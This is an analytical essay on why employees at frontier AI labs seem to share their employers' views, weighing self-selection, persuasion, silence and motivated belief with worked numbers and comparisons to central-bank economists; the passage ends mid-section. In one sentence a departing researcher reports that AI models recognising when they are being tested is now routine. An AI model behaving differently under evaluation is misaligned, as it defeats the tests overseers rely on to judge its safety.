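# Why staff at AI labs agree: self-selection, persuasion and silence as rival explanations

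## Three explanations for why staff at an AI lab agree

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies that train AI models among the most capable in existence. Their employees often appear to share the company's view of how dangerous the technology is and whether the company should keep building it. They may have joined because they already held that view, they may have come to it through what they saw at work, or those who disagree may be keeping quiet.

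"Insider agreement" is the degree to which a lab's staff appear to share a stated view. The term refers to apparent agreement because outsiders mostly see what staff say in public.

Lawmakers and the public listen to these employees partly because they work with models that nobody else can use. In September 2026 OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) used more than two dozen sources to describe staff who feared that some internal models were too dangerous to release. Almost nobody outside the two companies can test the models to see whether that fear is justified.

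Top researchers are also scarce, which gives them a say in what their employers do. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, described a 2025 hiring war that pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI staff say they helped move the company from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. Some researchers publicly criticized a political group that supports AI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later dropped a plan to give the group another $25 million. A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI.

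But the company pays these people partly in shares, so a statement that raises its value can make the speaker richer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, two months before his shares would have become his to keep. He told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation, though he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He evidently expected suspicion, since he insisted in his resignation post that AI developers' fear of their own technology was not a marketing stunt.

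### What staff can agree about

Staff can agree about at least three separate things:

1. AI is very powerful or very dangerous.
2. Their employer should keep building it.
3. Their employer's particular conduct (its pace, its safety rules, its contracts) is right.

Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone, and that "neither company is acting responsibly", meaning OpenAI and Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend), publicly agreed that they believe this, and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he added that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than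 people. The two barely differ on the danger, but Coxon quit and Hubinger stayed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than Hubinger. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), quotes Amodei agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and notes that Amodei then published a plan to keep building.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race will eventually cut corners or skip steps in oversight. His complaint about conduct is therefore partly an objection to building at this pace at all. Other disputes concern only conduct, and an employee could join them while still wanting the company to build as fast as it can. For example, Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* describes a letter in which hundreds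 of employees urged both companies to refuse the Pentagon permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight.

Staff who agree with their employer may also do so in quite different states of mind at different labs. Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed the stakes for civilization, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks well and raced anyway because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. This is one former employee's impression.

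### How much agreement there is

Explaining why staff agree requires first measuring how much they agree, and a good deal of disagreement became public in 2026. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's exit as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated departure or mass statement from frontier labs since 2023. After the resignation, Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in his own thread that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, that more senior employees worry more, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Marks was writing in a personal capacity and gave no count. Two dozen sources are also not enough to establish what share of a workforce holds a view.

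Even open protest can be hard to interpret. Staff who signed the July 2026 petition for government help in pacing AI were not clearly opposing their employers, since Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

A figure for staff opinion also needs a comparison, and the natural one is the candidate pool, meaning the people qualified for a lab's jobs, whether or not they apply. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher put a 5 percent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's figure is close to the second number, though his covered a single decade and the survey question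 had no time limit. If the candidate pool already worries about as much as the staff do, the staff's agreement about danger needs little explanation. Staff could still be unusual in agreeing that the company should keep building, which a survey about danger would not measure.

### Self-selection, persuasion and chilling

Self-selection produces agreement when people who already hold a view apply, get hired or stay, while others do not. Nobody has to change their mind. Applying is the first filter, because a person who thinks a company is doing harm will often not send a résumé.

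The second explanation is selection through hiring, some of which Anthropic does openly. All of its candidates go through a culture interview, and people familiar with the process told Axios that it includes a question about putting the mission ahead of the share price (*Anthropic candidates face blunt money question*, 2026). One applicant recalled an interviewer asking how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Someone on the anonymous workplace site Blind said they had answered honestly that they would not be happy, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer.

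This question seems to favor people who could accept stopping, which is different from favoring people who want the company to continue. It may also favor people who can tell what the interviewer wants to hear, and some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching. An interview can therefore raise the share of employees who profess a view more than the share who hold it.

The third filter is selection by exit, in which people who disagree leave. Suppose that 70 of a lab's 100 researchers think the company should keep building, and that 20 of the 30 who disagree resign. Support rises from 70 percent to 87.5 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. From outside, this can look like staff gradually coming around to the company's position.

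Persuasion is a sincere change of mind after joining, caused by information or arguments encountered at the lab. OpenAI explains its own policy positions this way. A spokesperson told Curi that they ultimately rest on "what we're seeing in our own technology" and on how fast it is progressing. Daily work could plausibly change minds. Coxon said that models that recognize when they are being tested, once a science-fiction idea, are now an ordinary part of working with these systems. An engineer who sees that happen may well revise an opinion formed from published papers. The engineer could move away from the employer's view as easily as toward it, and both count as persuasion.

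Chilling happens when people withhold or soften disagreement because speaking up seems risky. Their public statements (what they say or sign where their employer and outsiders can see it) then differ from their private beliefs (what they would say if no employer or colleague could learn of it). The risk does not have to be real. When OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, they said the company was punishing them for being outspoken about safety, and the company said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A colleague who believes the employees has a reason to keep quiet even if the company's account is true. Chilling can also affect job applicants. The applicant who described Anthropic's stock question would speak only anonymously, for fear of hurting future job opportunities.

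Fear of speaking out clearly doesn't silence everyone. Hubinger and Marks posted under their own names while still employed, and Curi describes largely freewheeling policies on what researchers may post online. But a scientist whom every competitor wants to hire risks less by speaking candidly than a recent graduate does, so the visible dissenters' candor may not reflect how safe everyone else feels.

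### Motivated belief

Agreement can also come from motivated belief, which fits none of these definitions. A motivated belief is sincere but shaped by pay, loyalty or status rather than evidence. It is not chilling, because the person would say the same thing in complete privacy, and it is not persuasion in the sense used here, because evidence did not produce it.

Jay Bailey, an engineer who spent eighteen months at the UK government's AI Security Institute, described on the Effective Altruism Forum how such a pull can go unnoticed. Bailey was applying for several jobs, including one at a frontier AI company, and was unsure whether joining a lab's safety team was a good way to reduce the risk of extinction. As a precaution that seemed unnecessary at the time, Bailey promised several close friends and family members to donate all the extra pay from taking a lab job over a less lucrative one.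 The lab job almost immediately became much less appealing, although Bailey had no offer yet, no specific sum was at stake, and Bailey already lived well below their means.

This is one person's introspection, and it concerns a change in the appeal of a job rather than in a belief about AI. Still, Bailey noticed the effect only by comparing the two situations. If that is typical, asking employees whether money affects their judgment will not reveal much, even if they answer honestly. Bailey advises being suspicious of any argument for joining powerful people who may be doing harm when joining them would also make you richer, and removing the incentive where possible.

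Money is also the easiest of these influences to remove, because staff can donate it. They would still want their colleagues' respect, and would still not want to think badly of work they have given years to.

### A prediction from someone considering the job

In 2026, a participant in an exchange on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers who worry about AI risk, was considering a job at Anthropic. They listed three reasons why a member of an organization might share its outlook: selection in who wanted to be there, discussion with colleagues, and systematic pressure, such as the selfish wish to keep the revenue coming. They guessed that if they had surprisingly Anthropic-like views after a year there, the cause would mostly be selection and discussion. They considered discussion common and broadly good. They thought pressure was mostly bad and granted that most people are susceptible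 to it, but they expected their own record of independence to protect them.

Another participant objected to that exemption because people so often believe, wrongly, that they are special and can resist groupthink, and cited Bailey's experience as an example of the pressure. A second objection was that if selection and pressure have already shaped most of the staff, they have also shaped which opinions a newcomer hears. A new employee might have no financial motive, weigh every argument fairly, and still drift toward their colleagues' views, because the arguments they hear come from people who do have a financial motive. The same critic also suspected that lab workers increasingly let AI models do their thinking and then pass the models' conclusions to colleagues as their own.

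Neither participant offered data, and a person's forecast of their own future opinions is weak evidence of anyone's actual opinions. But the second objection exposes a problem with persuasion as a category. The newcomer sincerely changed their mind because of an argument, so this counts as persuasion even if motivated belief determined which arguments were circulating. The problem affects what people learn from test results on an unreleased model less than what they learn from conversations over lunch, although colleagues also choose which tests to run.

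The exchange does not address chilling. Both participants asked what an employee would come to believe, but an outsider also does not know whether employees say what they believe.

### What each explanation is worth to an outsider

Suppose a legislator hears that nearly everyone at a lab thinks the company should keep building AI. If inside information persuaded the staff, the legislator has reason to take their view seriously and to ask for the information, since whatever convinced several hundred engineers should convince at least some independent experts who see it.

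If self-selection explains the agreement, the legislator can learn much less from the number of staff who agree. When a thousand people already agreed before they joined, their agreement is mostly evidence of whom the company attracts and hires. Their arguments may be excellent, and some of them perhaps chose the lab because they had thought about the question for longer than anyone else, but the legislator could have heard those arguments without counting the people who make them.

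If chilling keeps staff from voicing objections, the legislator does not yet know what they think and cannot treat their silence as agreement. A single named objection may stand for several unspoken ones. Asking staff confidentially would help with this but not with motivated belief, because people who have sincerely talked themselves into a view will repeat it in confidence.

The usual way to correct for motivated belief is to discount opinions that serve the speaker's interest and give more weight to those that go against it. This is fairly easy when an employee says the company should keep building. It is harder when an employee says AI could kill everyone, because the employee is both warning about the product and claiming that it is extraordinarily powerful, so some listeners take the statement as an admission against interest while others take it as advertising.

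## How the three explanations differ in theory

Self-selection, persuasion and chilling can all produce exactly the same public record. Four percentages show how. Each is the share of some group that holds one particular view, such as "this company should keep building AI":

- G is the share of the candidate pool that holds the view.
- E is the share of the staff who held it when they joined.
- B is the share of the staff who privately hold it now.
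- P is the share of the staff who express it in public.

The difference between what staff say and what the pool thinks then splits into three parts:

P − G = (E − G) + (B − E) + (P − B)

E − G is selection, or how far the staff already differed from the pool when they arrived. B − E is change since then, and P − B is concealment. The equation holds for any numbers because E and B cancel out, so it only divides the total difference into parts and doesn't explain anything by itself.

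At a hypothetical lab, 90 percent of staff publicly support continuing, while 40 percent of the candidate pool agrees. The table gives four ways to account for the 50-point gap.

| Invented lab | G | E | B | P | Selection | Change | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 40 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Change only | 40 | 40 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Concealment only | 40 | 40 | 40 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
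| Mixture | 40 | 65 | 75 | 90 | 25 | 10 | 15 |

An outsider can observe P and might estimate G from a survey of the field, but both are the same in every row. The labs differ only in E and B, and measuring those requires asking employees questions that an outsider usually can't ask.

The parts can also be negative. Suppose G is 40, E is 70, B is 20 and P is 40. This lab hired mostly enthusiasts, most of them lost their enthusiasm on the job, and some of the disillusioned still profess the old view. Its staff would appear to hold the view as often as the rest of the field, so a small gap between P and G doesn't show that all three effects are small.

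### Complications in the accounting

The equation can miscount selection by exit as change. Suppose a company has 100 employees, 60 of whom agree with it. If 20 of the 40 dissenters leave, 60 of the remaining 80 employees agree, or 75 percent. Comparing the original 60 percent with the current 75 percent would wrongly count the 15-point difference as change. Calculating E only for the employees who remain avoids this error. E is then also 75 percent, so the change is zero and the departures count as selection.

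Growth causes the same problem. If the original 100 employees all stay and the company hires 100 more, 90 of whom agree, overall agreement is again 75 percent. A researcher therefore has to follow individuals from their first day rather than rely on yearly staff averages, especially at companies that grow quickly.

Silence can produce a lopsided record without anyone saying anything false. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 employees agree with it and 60 disagree. If 36 of those who agree and 4 of those who disagree speak publicly, 90 percent of the speakers agree. The distortion depends on how much more often one side speaks than the other. Here, supporters speak at 13.5 times the rate of dissenters, which turns private odds of 2 to 3 into public odds of 9 to 1. If both sides spoke half as often, the public figure would still be 90 percent.

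Some of the quiet 60 may not be chilled, but may simply dislike posting online or not care enough to bother. The equation counts all of them under concealment, so P − B is better read as an upper bound on chilling, at least when the slant comes from who speaks.

B − E has a similar weakness, because it measures how much people's opinions changed but not why. The 10 points in the mixed lab could come from alarming or reassuring test results, or from three years of stock grants and friendly colleagues. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophical paper on how laypeople can judge specialists, argues that interests can make even sincere people's opinions less accurate. Motivated belief can also begin before someone starts work. Bailey noticed the pull of a lab salary before receiving an offer, and any opinion it changed would have been counted in E and mistaken for selection.

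The choice of candidate pool changes the answer too. G might be 40 if the pool is everyone with the technical skills for the job, and 60 if it is only those who have followed the debate about AI risk closely. In the mixed lab, switching to the narrower pool cuts selection from 25 points to 5 and the total from 50 to 30, while change and concealment stay the same. The broad pool is suitable for asking whom the company filters out, and the narrow one for asking whether its staff differ from other people who have thought about AI risk.

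The pool outside the company can also be biased. Goldman warns that a bias can affect a whole discipline, for example when researchers exaggerate the strength of their evidence to win funding. If most machine learning researchers want the field to keep growing, a lab whose staff match them exactly could still be biased.

### How selection builds up

The standard theory of how organizations fill up with similar people is the attraction-selection-attrition model, which the psychologist Benjamin Schneider published in 1987. As *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) summarizes it, an organization attracts people like those already in it, hires the similar applicants, and loses the people who don't fit. Schneider was arguing against colleagues who explained behavior at work mainly by the situation people find themselves in. He thought the people largely created the situation.

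The model matters here because several mild filters can add up to a strong one. In the earlier pool, 40 percent agree with the company (the numbers are again invented). If people who agree are twice as likely to apply, 57 percent of applicants agree. If interviewers then accept agreeing applicants at twice the rate of the others, 73 percent of new hires agree. If half of the dissenters later leave and everyone else stays, agreement rises to 84 percent. None of these steps requires a loyalty test, and a manager responsible for only one of them could honestly say that the company employs plenty of people who disagree.

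The cycle also reinforces itself. Once departures have raised agreement among these employees from 73 to 84 percent, the next applicants can see more clearly what the staff believe, and the remaining dissenters have fewer allies.

Schneider was thinking more of personality than of opinions, and the evidence on personality is mixed. Schneider, Smith and colleagues found in *Personality and organizations* that managers within the same organization had relatively similar personalities. However, *Do People Make the Place?* reported only weak support for the attraction step, and *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* found no link between personality fit and leaving. The similarity among managers is also not specific evidence for selection, because theories in which organizations mold their members predict it too. Selection and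 molding are even harder to tell apart at AI labs, since opinions about AI are presumably easier to change than personalities.

### A company that hires only the unworried

In *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* (2025), Vojta Kovařík applied the selection argument to AI companies. He imagined a company with two options. Option A has a 10 percent chance of destroying the world and otherwise changes nothing. Under Option B, the company would certainly lose 20 percent of its market share. For a company that cares only about money, extinction is no worse than bankruptcy, so it should choose A, even though its employees presumably would not want that.

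The company can get its way by hiring selectively. Kovařík assumes that the true risk of option A is 10 percent and that people's estimates of it vary at random. If the company hires only people whose estimates are low enough to make the risk acceptable, every employee sincerely but mistakenly believes that A is the right choice.

Suppose the true risk is 10 percent and estimates in the candidate pool are spread evenly between 0 and 20 percent, so their average is correct. Suppose also that only people with estimates below 5 percent, a quarter of the pool, find the risk acceptable. If the company hires only from that quarter, its staff will all agree that the risk is acceptable, and their average estimate will be 2.5 percent, a quarter of the true figure. In the terms of the equation, G is 25 while E, B and P are all 100. A confidential survey would find the same agreement, because nobody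 is hiding their views.

Kovařík stresses that nobody has to plan this. A vague preference for "culture fit" could do it, and so could worried people declining to apply. He describes several other mechanisms as well, and they show that one management practice can affect more than one term of the equation:

- A company can hire people who are shy about speaking up. This is selection, but it acts on temperament and leaves opinion alone, so its effect appears as concealment (P − B).
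- A company can fire or sideline people who dissent. Each employee then reasons that a replacement would do the work anyway, so objecting achieves nothing unless colleagues object at the same time. Compliance can look rational even if every single employee opposes the plan.
- A company can keep information in separate teams. If recognizing a danger requires knowing three facts, and three teams that rarely talk know one each, all of them have inside information and none of them has reason to worry.

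The last mechanism challenges the assumption that insiders know best. Their agreement could reflect access to real evidence and still be wrong, because none of them saw enough of it at once.

Kovařík offered this as proof that such a company could exist and did not claim to know how much each mechanism matters in practice. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, replied that selective hiring is very real there but that compartmentalization probably explains little.

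The model fits some labs better than others. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but still works at Anthropic, so a filter for low risk estimates cannot explain why he works there. Another commenter on Kovařík's post offered a possible explanation, suggesting that many employees think their company is taking a serious risk but that its bankruptcy would give power to somebody less responsible. The commenter thought this might be sensible for people who know their company will use its power well, but found it worrying that people at so many different AI companies believe this about their own.

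Kovařík's argument also applies, with little change, to the belief that one's own lab is the most responsible. Opinions about which lab is the most responsible also vary, and people tend to apply to the one they rate highest. Each lab would then be full of employees who sincerely believe it is the most responsible, and most employees across the labs would have to be wrong.

### Why people hide what they think

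The economist Timur Kuran developed the most influential theory of concealment to explain revolutions. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) asked why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised almost everyone but seemed inevitable afterwards. Sixteen months before Iran's monarchy ended, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, leading the opposition from exile, said publicly that the monarchy was about to fall but told close associates that the Shah would survive.

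Kuran answers that Iranians who disliked the regime had hidden their dislike, so nobody could see how many of them there were. He calls this preference falsification. A person's private preference is the position they would take in a secret ballot, and they falsify it when they express a different one in public.

In his model, each person weighs reputation and integrity. Siding with a camp brings more rewards the larger that camp is. Misrepresenting oneself is unpleasant, and more so the further the public position is from the private one. People ignore the effect of their choice on the outcome, because one voice among millions would not change it.

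Applied to a lab, let x be an employee's private position, from 0 (entirely with the company) to 1 (entirely against it), and let S be the share of colleagues the employee expects to oppose the company openly. Kuran's formulas for the value of each choice are:

- Supporting the company: f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)
- Opposing it: F(S) + N(x)

The functions f and F give the reputational rewards, and N gives the value of integrity. All three rise with the number in the brackets. In the simplest version, they rise one for one with that number, and the starting value is the same for both camps. An employee then opposes the company openly when x + S is greater than 1.

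Suppose that every employee has an x of 0.8, meaning strong private opposition, and expects 10 percent of colleagues to speak out. The sum is 0.9, and everyone publicly supports the company. Then a well-known researcher resigns, and employees begin to expect 25 percent. The sum is now 1.05, and everyone publicly opposes the company. Public support has fallen from 100 percent to zero without any change in private opinion. Real employees would differ from one another, and the strongest opponents would speak out first, each making it a little easier for the next.

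Before the resignation, this workforce was in a state of pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but each wrongly thinks that few others do. Employees drew the same false conclusion from the public record as outsiders did. Asking staff what their colleagues thought would therefore not have exposed the problem; only asking them in confidence for their own views would have.

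Under this theory, a sudden wave of open letters is also hard to interpret. Staff may have just learned something frightening, or they may have held the same opinions for a long time and only now believe it is safe to voice them. Kuran adds that a revolution exposes so many hidden grievances that writers can construct almost any explanation of it afterwards.

Two of Kuran's assumptions fit AI labs imperfectly. He assumes that people always do best by joining one camp or the other. But an engineer can usually say nothing, which compromises their integrity less than praising a plan they dislike. Chilling at a lab would then look more like the 56 silent dissenters in the earlier example than like widespread insincerity. He also assumes that no individual affects the outcome, which is roughly true of a junior employee but less true of the researchers whose objections, by Curi's account, helped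 shift OpenAI's politics.

### Why similarity and influence look alike

Even if staff spoke with complete candor, selection and persuasion would remain hard to separate. The statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas explained why with a question that parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, list six reasons why a boy named Ian might say yes:

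1. Joey's example inspires him.
2. Joey infects him with a parasite that suppresses the fear of falling.
3. They became friends because both like jumping off bridges.
4. They met through a thrill-seeking club with a public membership list.
5. They became friends over roller coasters, which both enjoy because of a taste for thrills that nobody has measured.
6. They are both on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, and it is collapsing.

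In all six cases an observer sees two friends jump, but restraining Joey would keep Ian on the bridge only in the cases where something passes from Joey to Ian. Persuasion at a lab resembles Ian following Joey's example, and self-selection resembles the cases where the boys became friends because they were already alike. The collapsing bridge is like news that changes everyone's mind at once, inside and outside the company.

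Homophily is the tendency of similar people to associate with each other. Shalizi and Thomas proved that when an unmeasured trait drives homophily and also affects behavior, researchers cannot separate homophily from influence using ordinary observational data. For example, Joey and Ian may have become friends because they share a taste for thrills that researchers did not measure. Joey's past behavior is a clue to his taste, and so to Ian's, which affects what Ian does next. Joey's past behavior therefore predicts Ian's future behavior even if Joey has no effect on him. Controlling for Ian's own past behavior or for measured traits does not remove the problem.

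The argument about friendship also applies to an AI lab, where staff share an employer. If the views of senior staff last year predict those of junior staff this year, the seniors may have persuaded the juniors, or the company may have hired both groups for the same way of thinking.

Shalizi and Thomas then ran a simulation that undermines an obvious remedy, tracking opinions over time. They simulated 400 people with a hidden trait who formed friendships with others like themselves. Everyone's behavior drifted, faster in people with more of the trait, but nobody influenced anybody else. Over 5,000 runs, a standard regression still tended to show friends affecting each other. It also tended to show that people's behavior was tied more closely to that of the friends they named than to that of the people who named them, a pattern earlier researchers had taken as a sign of real influence.

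A lab might hire people whose views are already moving toward its own. They would arrive with mixed opinions and agree with the lab three years later, but they would have come to the same views if they had never joined. B − E would be large even though the effect of persuasion was zero. Detecting this requires a comparison with similar people who did not join.

A second simulation showed that the opposite confusion is also possible. People belonged to one of two types and mostly befriended their own type. Each person's initial choice was set by coin flip, so type and choice were unrelated at first. At each step, a randomly chosen person copied a random friend's choice, with a very small chance of doing the opposite. After 3,000 steps, copying alone had made one choice clearly associated with one type. The same could happen at a lab where former academics and former startup engineers eat lunch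 at different tables. Each table would converge on an opinion, and a visitor would wrongly conclude that people's backgrounds had determined their views.

Later work only partly solved the problem. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) notes that researchers generally cannot measure every trait that draws people together unless they control the data collection and can gather very detailed data. In *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations*, Shalizi and McFowland (2016) proved that the pattern of ties can substitute for the hidden trait, because similar people end up in the same clusters. With a large enough network, a researcher can then estimate influence correctly. But the proof assumes that the network formed exactly according to one of two standard models and that the researcher knows which one,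 along with several other conditions. Without such conditions, they wrote, the same data fit infinitely many mixtures of influence and similarity. *A Bayesian Approach to Estimate Causal Peer Influence* (Um, Sweet and Adhikari, 2024) extended the method and found no significant peer influence on teachers' beliefs about mathematics education.

The proof applies only to observational data, so an experiment could still detect persuasion. But better statistics won't let an outsider who has only a list of employees and their public opinions over time determine whether persuasion caused the agreement.

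### How much an insider's opinion is worth

How much the staff's agreement should change an outsider's mind depends on which explanation is right. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of such evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose that an informed employee endorses a plan 80 percent of the time when the plan is safe and 20 percent of the time when it is not. (Nobody knows the real figures for lab employees.) One endorsement then multiplies the odds that the plan is safe by 4, so a legislator who started at even odds should now think the plan 80 percent likely to be safe. Ten independent endorsements would multiply the odds by about a million, which would remove almost any initial doubt.

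But colleagues are seldom independent. Suppose all ten rely on the same internal test report, which is favorable for 80 percent of safe plans and 20 percent of unsafe ones, and they always adopt its conclusion. Their ten endorsements then have a combined ratio of 4, the same as a single endorsement. If each employee instead has a 10 percent chance of misreading the report, one endorsement has a ratio of about 2.8, and ten unanimous endorsements have a combined ratio of almost 4. Even a thousand endorsements could not raise the ratio above 4, because they are only evidence of what the report concluded.

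Goldman gives the extreme case of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once the guru's opinion is known, a follower's agreement adds no information. Goldman shows that the same is true of someone who adopts a leader's opinion only some of the time, say 40 percent, if they are just as likely to adopt it when the leader is wrong as when the leader is right. He calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector."

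A second person's agreement adds weight to a claim when that person could have caught the first person's mistake. According to Goldman, this can happen if the second person has separate evidence, such as their own experiment, or has listened to the first person's reasons, looked hard for objections and found that the objections failed. The two people need not be completely independent. An Anthropic engineer who tried to refute a colleague's safety argument and could not has added support for it, even though both of them started from the same report.

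Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The objection has some intuitive support, since followers usually choose whom to follow and may choose well. If many capable researchers leave other labs to work under a particular scientist, that seems to be evidence about the scientist's judgment, though much weaker evidence than a similar number of separate investigations would be. Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, holds that how far to update on two experts depends on how they are related. For a lab, this means that a head count is of little use without some idea of who relied on whom.

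If employees would endorse the plan whatever the facts, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's view of it. Kovařík's hypothetical staff are an example, because the company would have hired people with low risk estimates whether the true risk was 10 percent or zero. An outsider would learn more by asking the whole candidate pool.

Most workforces are presumably somewhere in between. If half the staff would endorse any plan and the other half endorse safe and unsafe plans at the original rates, a randomly chosen employee endorses a safe plan 90 percent of the time and an unsafe one 60 percent of the time. The ratio between those two rates falls from 4 to 1.5.

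Objections lose none of their value as evidence in this company, because people who endorse everything never object, so every objection comes from the informative half. An employee objects to a safe plan 10 percent of the time and to an unsafe one 40 percent of the time, so one objection still divides the odds that the plan is safe by 4. If the opinions are independent, it takes four endorsements to outweigh one objection. Objections are weaker evidence if some employees object to everything, or object because of a grudge or a job offer from a competitor.

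Another company might have no such yes-men, and everyone's private opinion might be informative, but half of those who privately disagree might claim to agree. Its staff would publicly endorse safe plans 90 percent of the time and unsafe ones 60 percent of the time, the same figures as before. Selection and chilling can therefore reduce the value of a public endorsement by exactly the same amount, and no number of public endorsements will show which of them is responsible. A confidential survey would distinguish them. At the chilled company, it would restore the ratio of 4, because the staff's private opinions are informative. At the company with the yes-men, the ratio would stay at 1.5.

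### What each explanation predicts

Selection, persuasion, chilling and motivated belief would each produce different evidence outside the public record. The table shows what to expect from the pure form of each. A large gap between private and public views points only to chilling. The views staff held when they joined are the best evidence for telling selection apart from the other three, provided someone recorded them at the time, since people who have changed their minds may misremember their old opinions.

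Persuasion and motivated belief are the hardest pair to tell apart, because both leave staff with sincere views that they didn't hold when they joined. The best test is to give outsiders the same information and see whether they change their minds too. This test can miss real persuasion, though, because some of what convinces an engineer may come from months of working with a model, and documents can't convey that experience.

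| | Self-selection | Persuasion | Chilling | Motivated belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views at entry | Already close to the company's | Close to the candidate pool's | Close to the candidate pool's | Close to the pool's, unless wanting the job has already shifted them |
| Change with tenure | Little in any individual; the average rises as dissenters leave | Individuals change, mostly after they see inside information | Private views stay the same; open dissent fades as people learn its cost | Individuals change as pay, loyalty and status build up |
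| Gap between private and public views | Small | Small | Large | Small |
| Leavers | Many disagreed from early on and leave for that reason | Most keep the company's view after they go | Some voice objections they had kept to themselves, unless a contract still restrains them | Views drift back once the pay and the colleagues are gone |
| Outsiders given the same information | Remain as divided as the pool | Move toward the staff's view | Remain near the pool's view, which staff privately share | Remain roughly where they were |

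## Studies that separated the explanations in other professions

Economists and judges leave better records of their opinions than AI staff do. Economists at central banks and universities publish numerical answers to the same questions, and American federal judges sign decisions for decades. Researchers have used these records, along with internal documents and confidential interviews, to study why people in an institution agree. None of them measured people's views when they joined, their private beliefs and their public statements together, so each study rules out only some of the explanations.

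### Insiders and outsiders answering the same question

After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought huge amounts of bonds to stimulate their economies, a policy known as quantitative easing (QE). Their own economists then helped judge whether it had worked. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) collected 54 studies of QE in the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area. About 60 percent of the studies' 116 authors worked mainly for a central bank. For each study, the team recorded the estimated peak effect of QE on output and prices.

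| | At least one central bank author | No central bank author |
|---|---|---|
| Average peak effect on output | 1.75% | 1.00% |
| Average peak effect on prices | 1.79% | 0.54% |
| Share finding a statistically significant effect on output | 100% | 50% |
| Share finding a statistically significant effect on prices | 89% | 75% |

Central bankers also described their results more positively. This held, though less firmly, when the team compared abstracts reporting effects of the same size.

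A few studies with very large estimates strongly affect the averages. Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, reran the analysis with methods that give such outliers less weight. They compared papers written only by central bankers with papers written only by academics. For a QE program worth 1 percent of GDP, the gap in the estimated peak effect on output was 0.16 percentage points in an ordinary regression, 0.06 in a median regression, and 0.02 with a method that resists outliers more strongly. Neither of the smaller figures was statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference in tone remained.

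In a reply, Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues objected that the outliers were credible studies, mostly from respectable journals, and that leading central bankers had cited many of them in speeches. They also estimated the gap at many points along the range from the most pessimistic studies to the most optimistic. It was positive throughout but mostly not statistically significant, and it was largest near the optimistic end. This is fairly weak evidence that a typical central banker finds larger effects, but better evidence that central banks produce the most optimistic studies, which are the ones newspapers and governors quote.

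Both sides of this dispute had ties to central banks. Weale and Wieladek worked at the Bank of England when they published one of the 54 studies, and three of the four original authors held central bank posts by the time of the reply.

Even if the gap is real, it is only the difference between what insiders and comparable outsiders say in public (P − G in the earlier equation). Fabo and colleagues acknowledge that economists who believe in government intervention may choose central banks while skeptics choose universities, and that they have no evidence for or against this. Central bankers may also know more about QE. Fabo and colleagues doubted that better research explained the gap, because the two groups' papers did about equally well in journals, but a journal's ranking is a rough guide to whether an estimate is right. Academics are also not a neutral baseline, since they have their own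 reasons to want publishable results.

Measuring selection would require knowing what these economists thought before their first central bank job. Some of them presumably wrote a dissertation or an early paper that would offer some evidence.

### What happens to people who disagree

If staff seem to agree because fear keeps dissenters silent, dissent should be penalized, or staff should at least expect it to be. Fabo and colleagues looked for such a penalty in promotions by scoring job titles on a six-point scale and following 27 central bank economists after the release of their papers. When a paper's estimate of the peak effect on output was one standard deviation higher, its author's next career change was about 0.6 of a rank better, where a full rank is the step from economist to senior economist.

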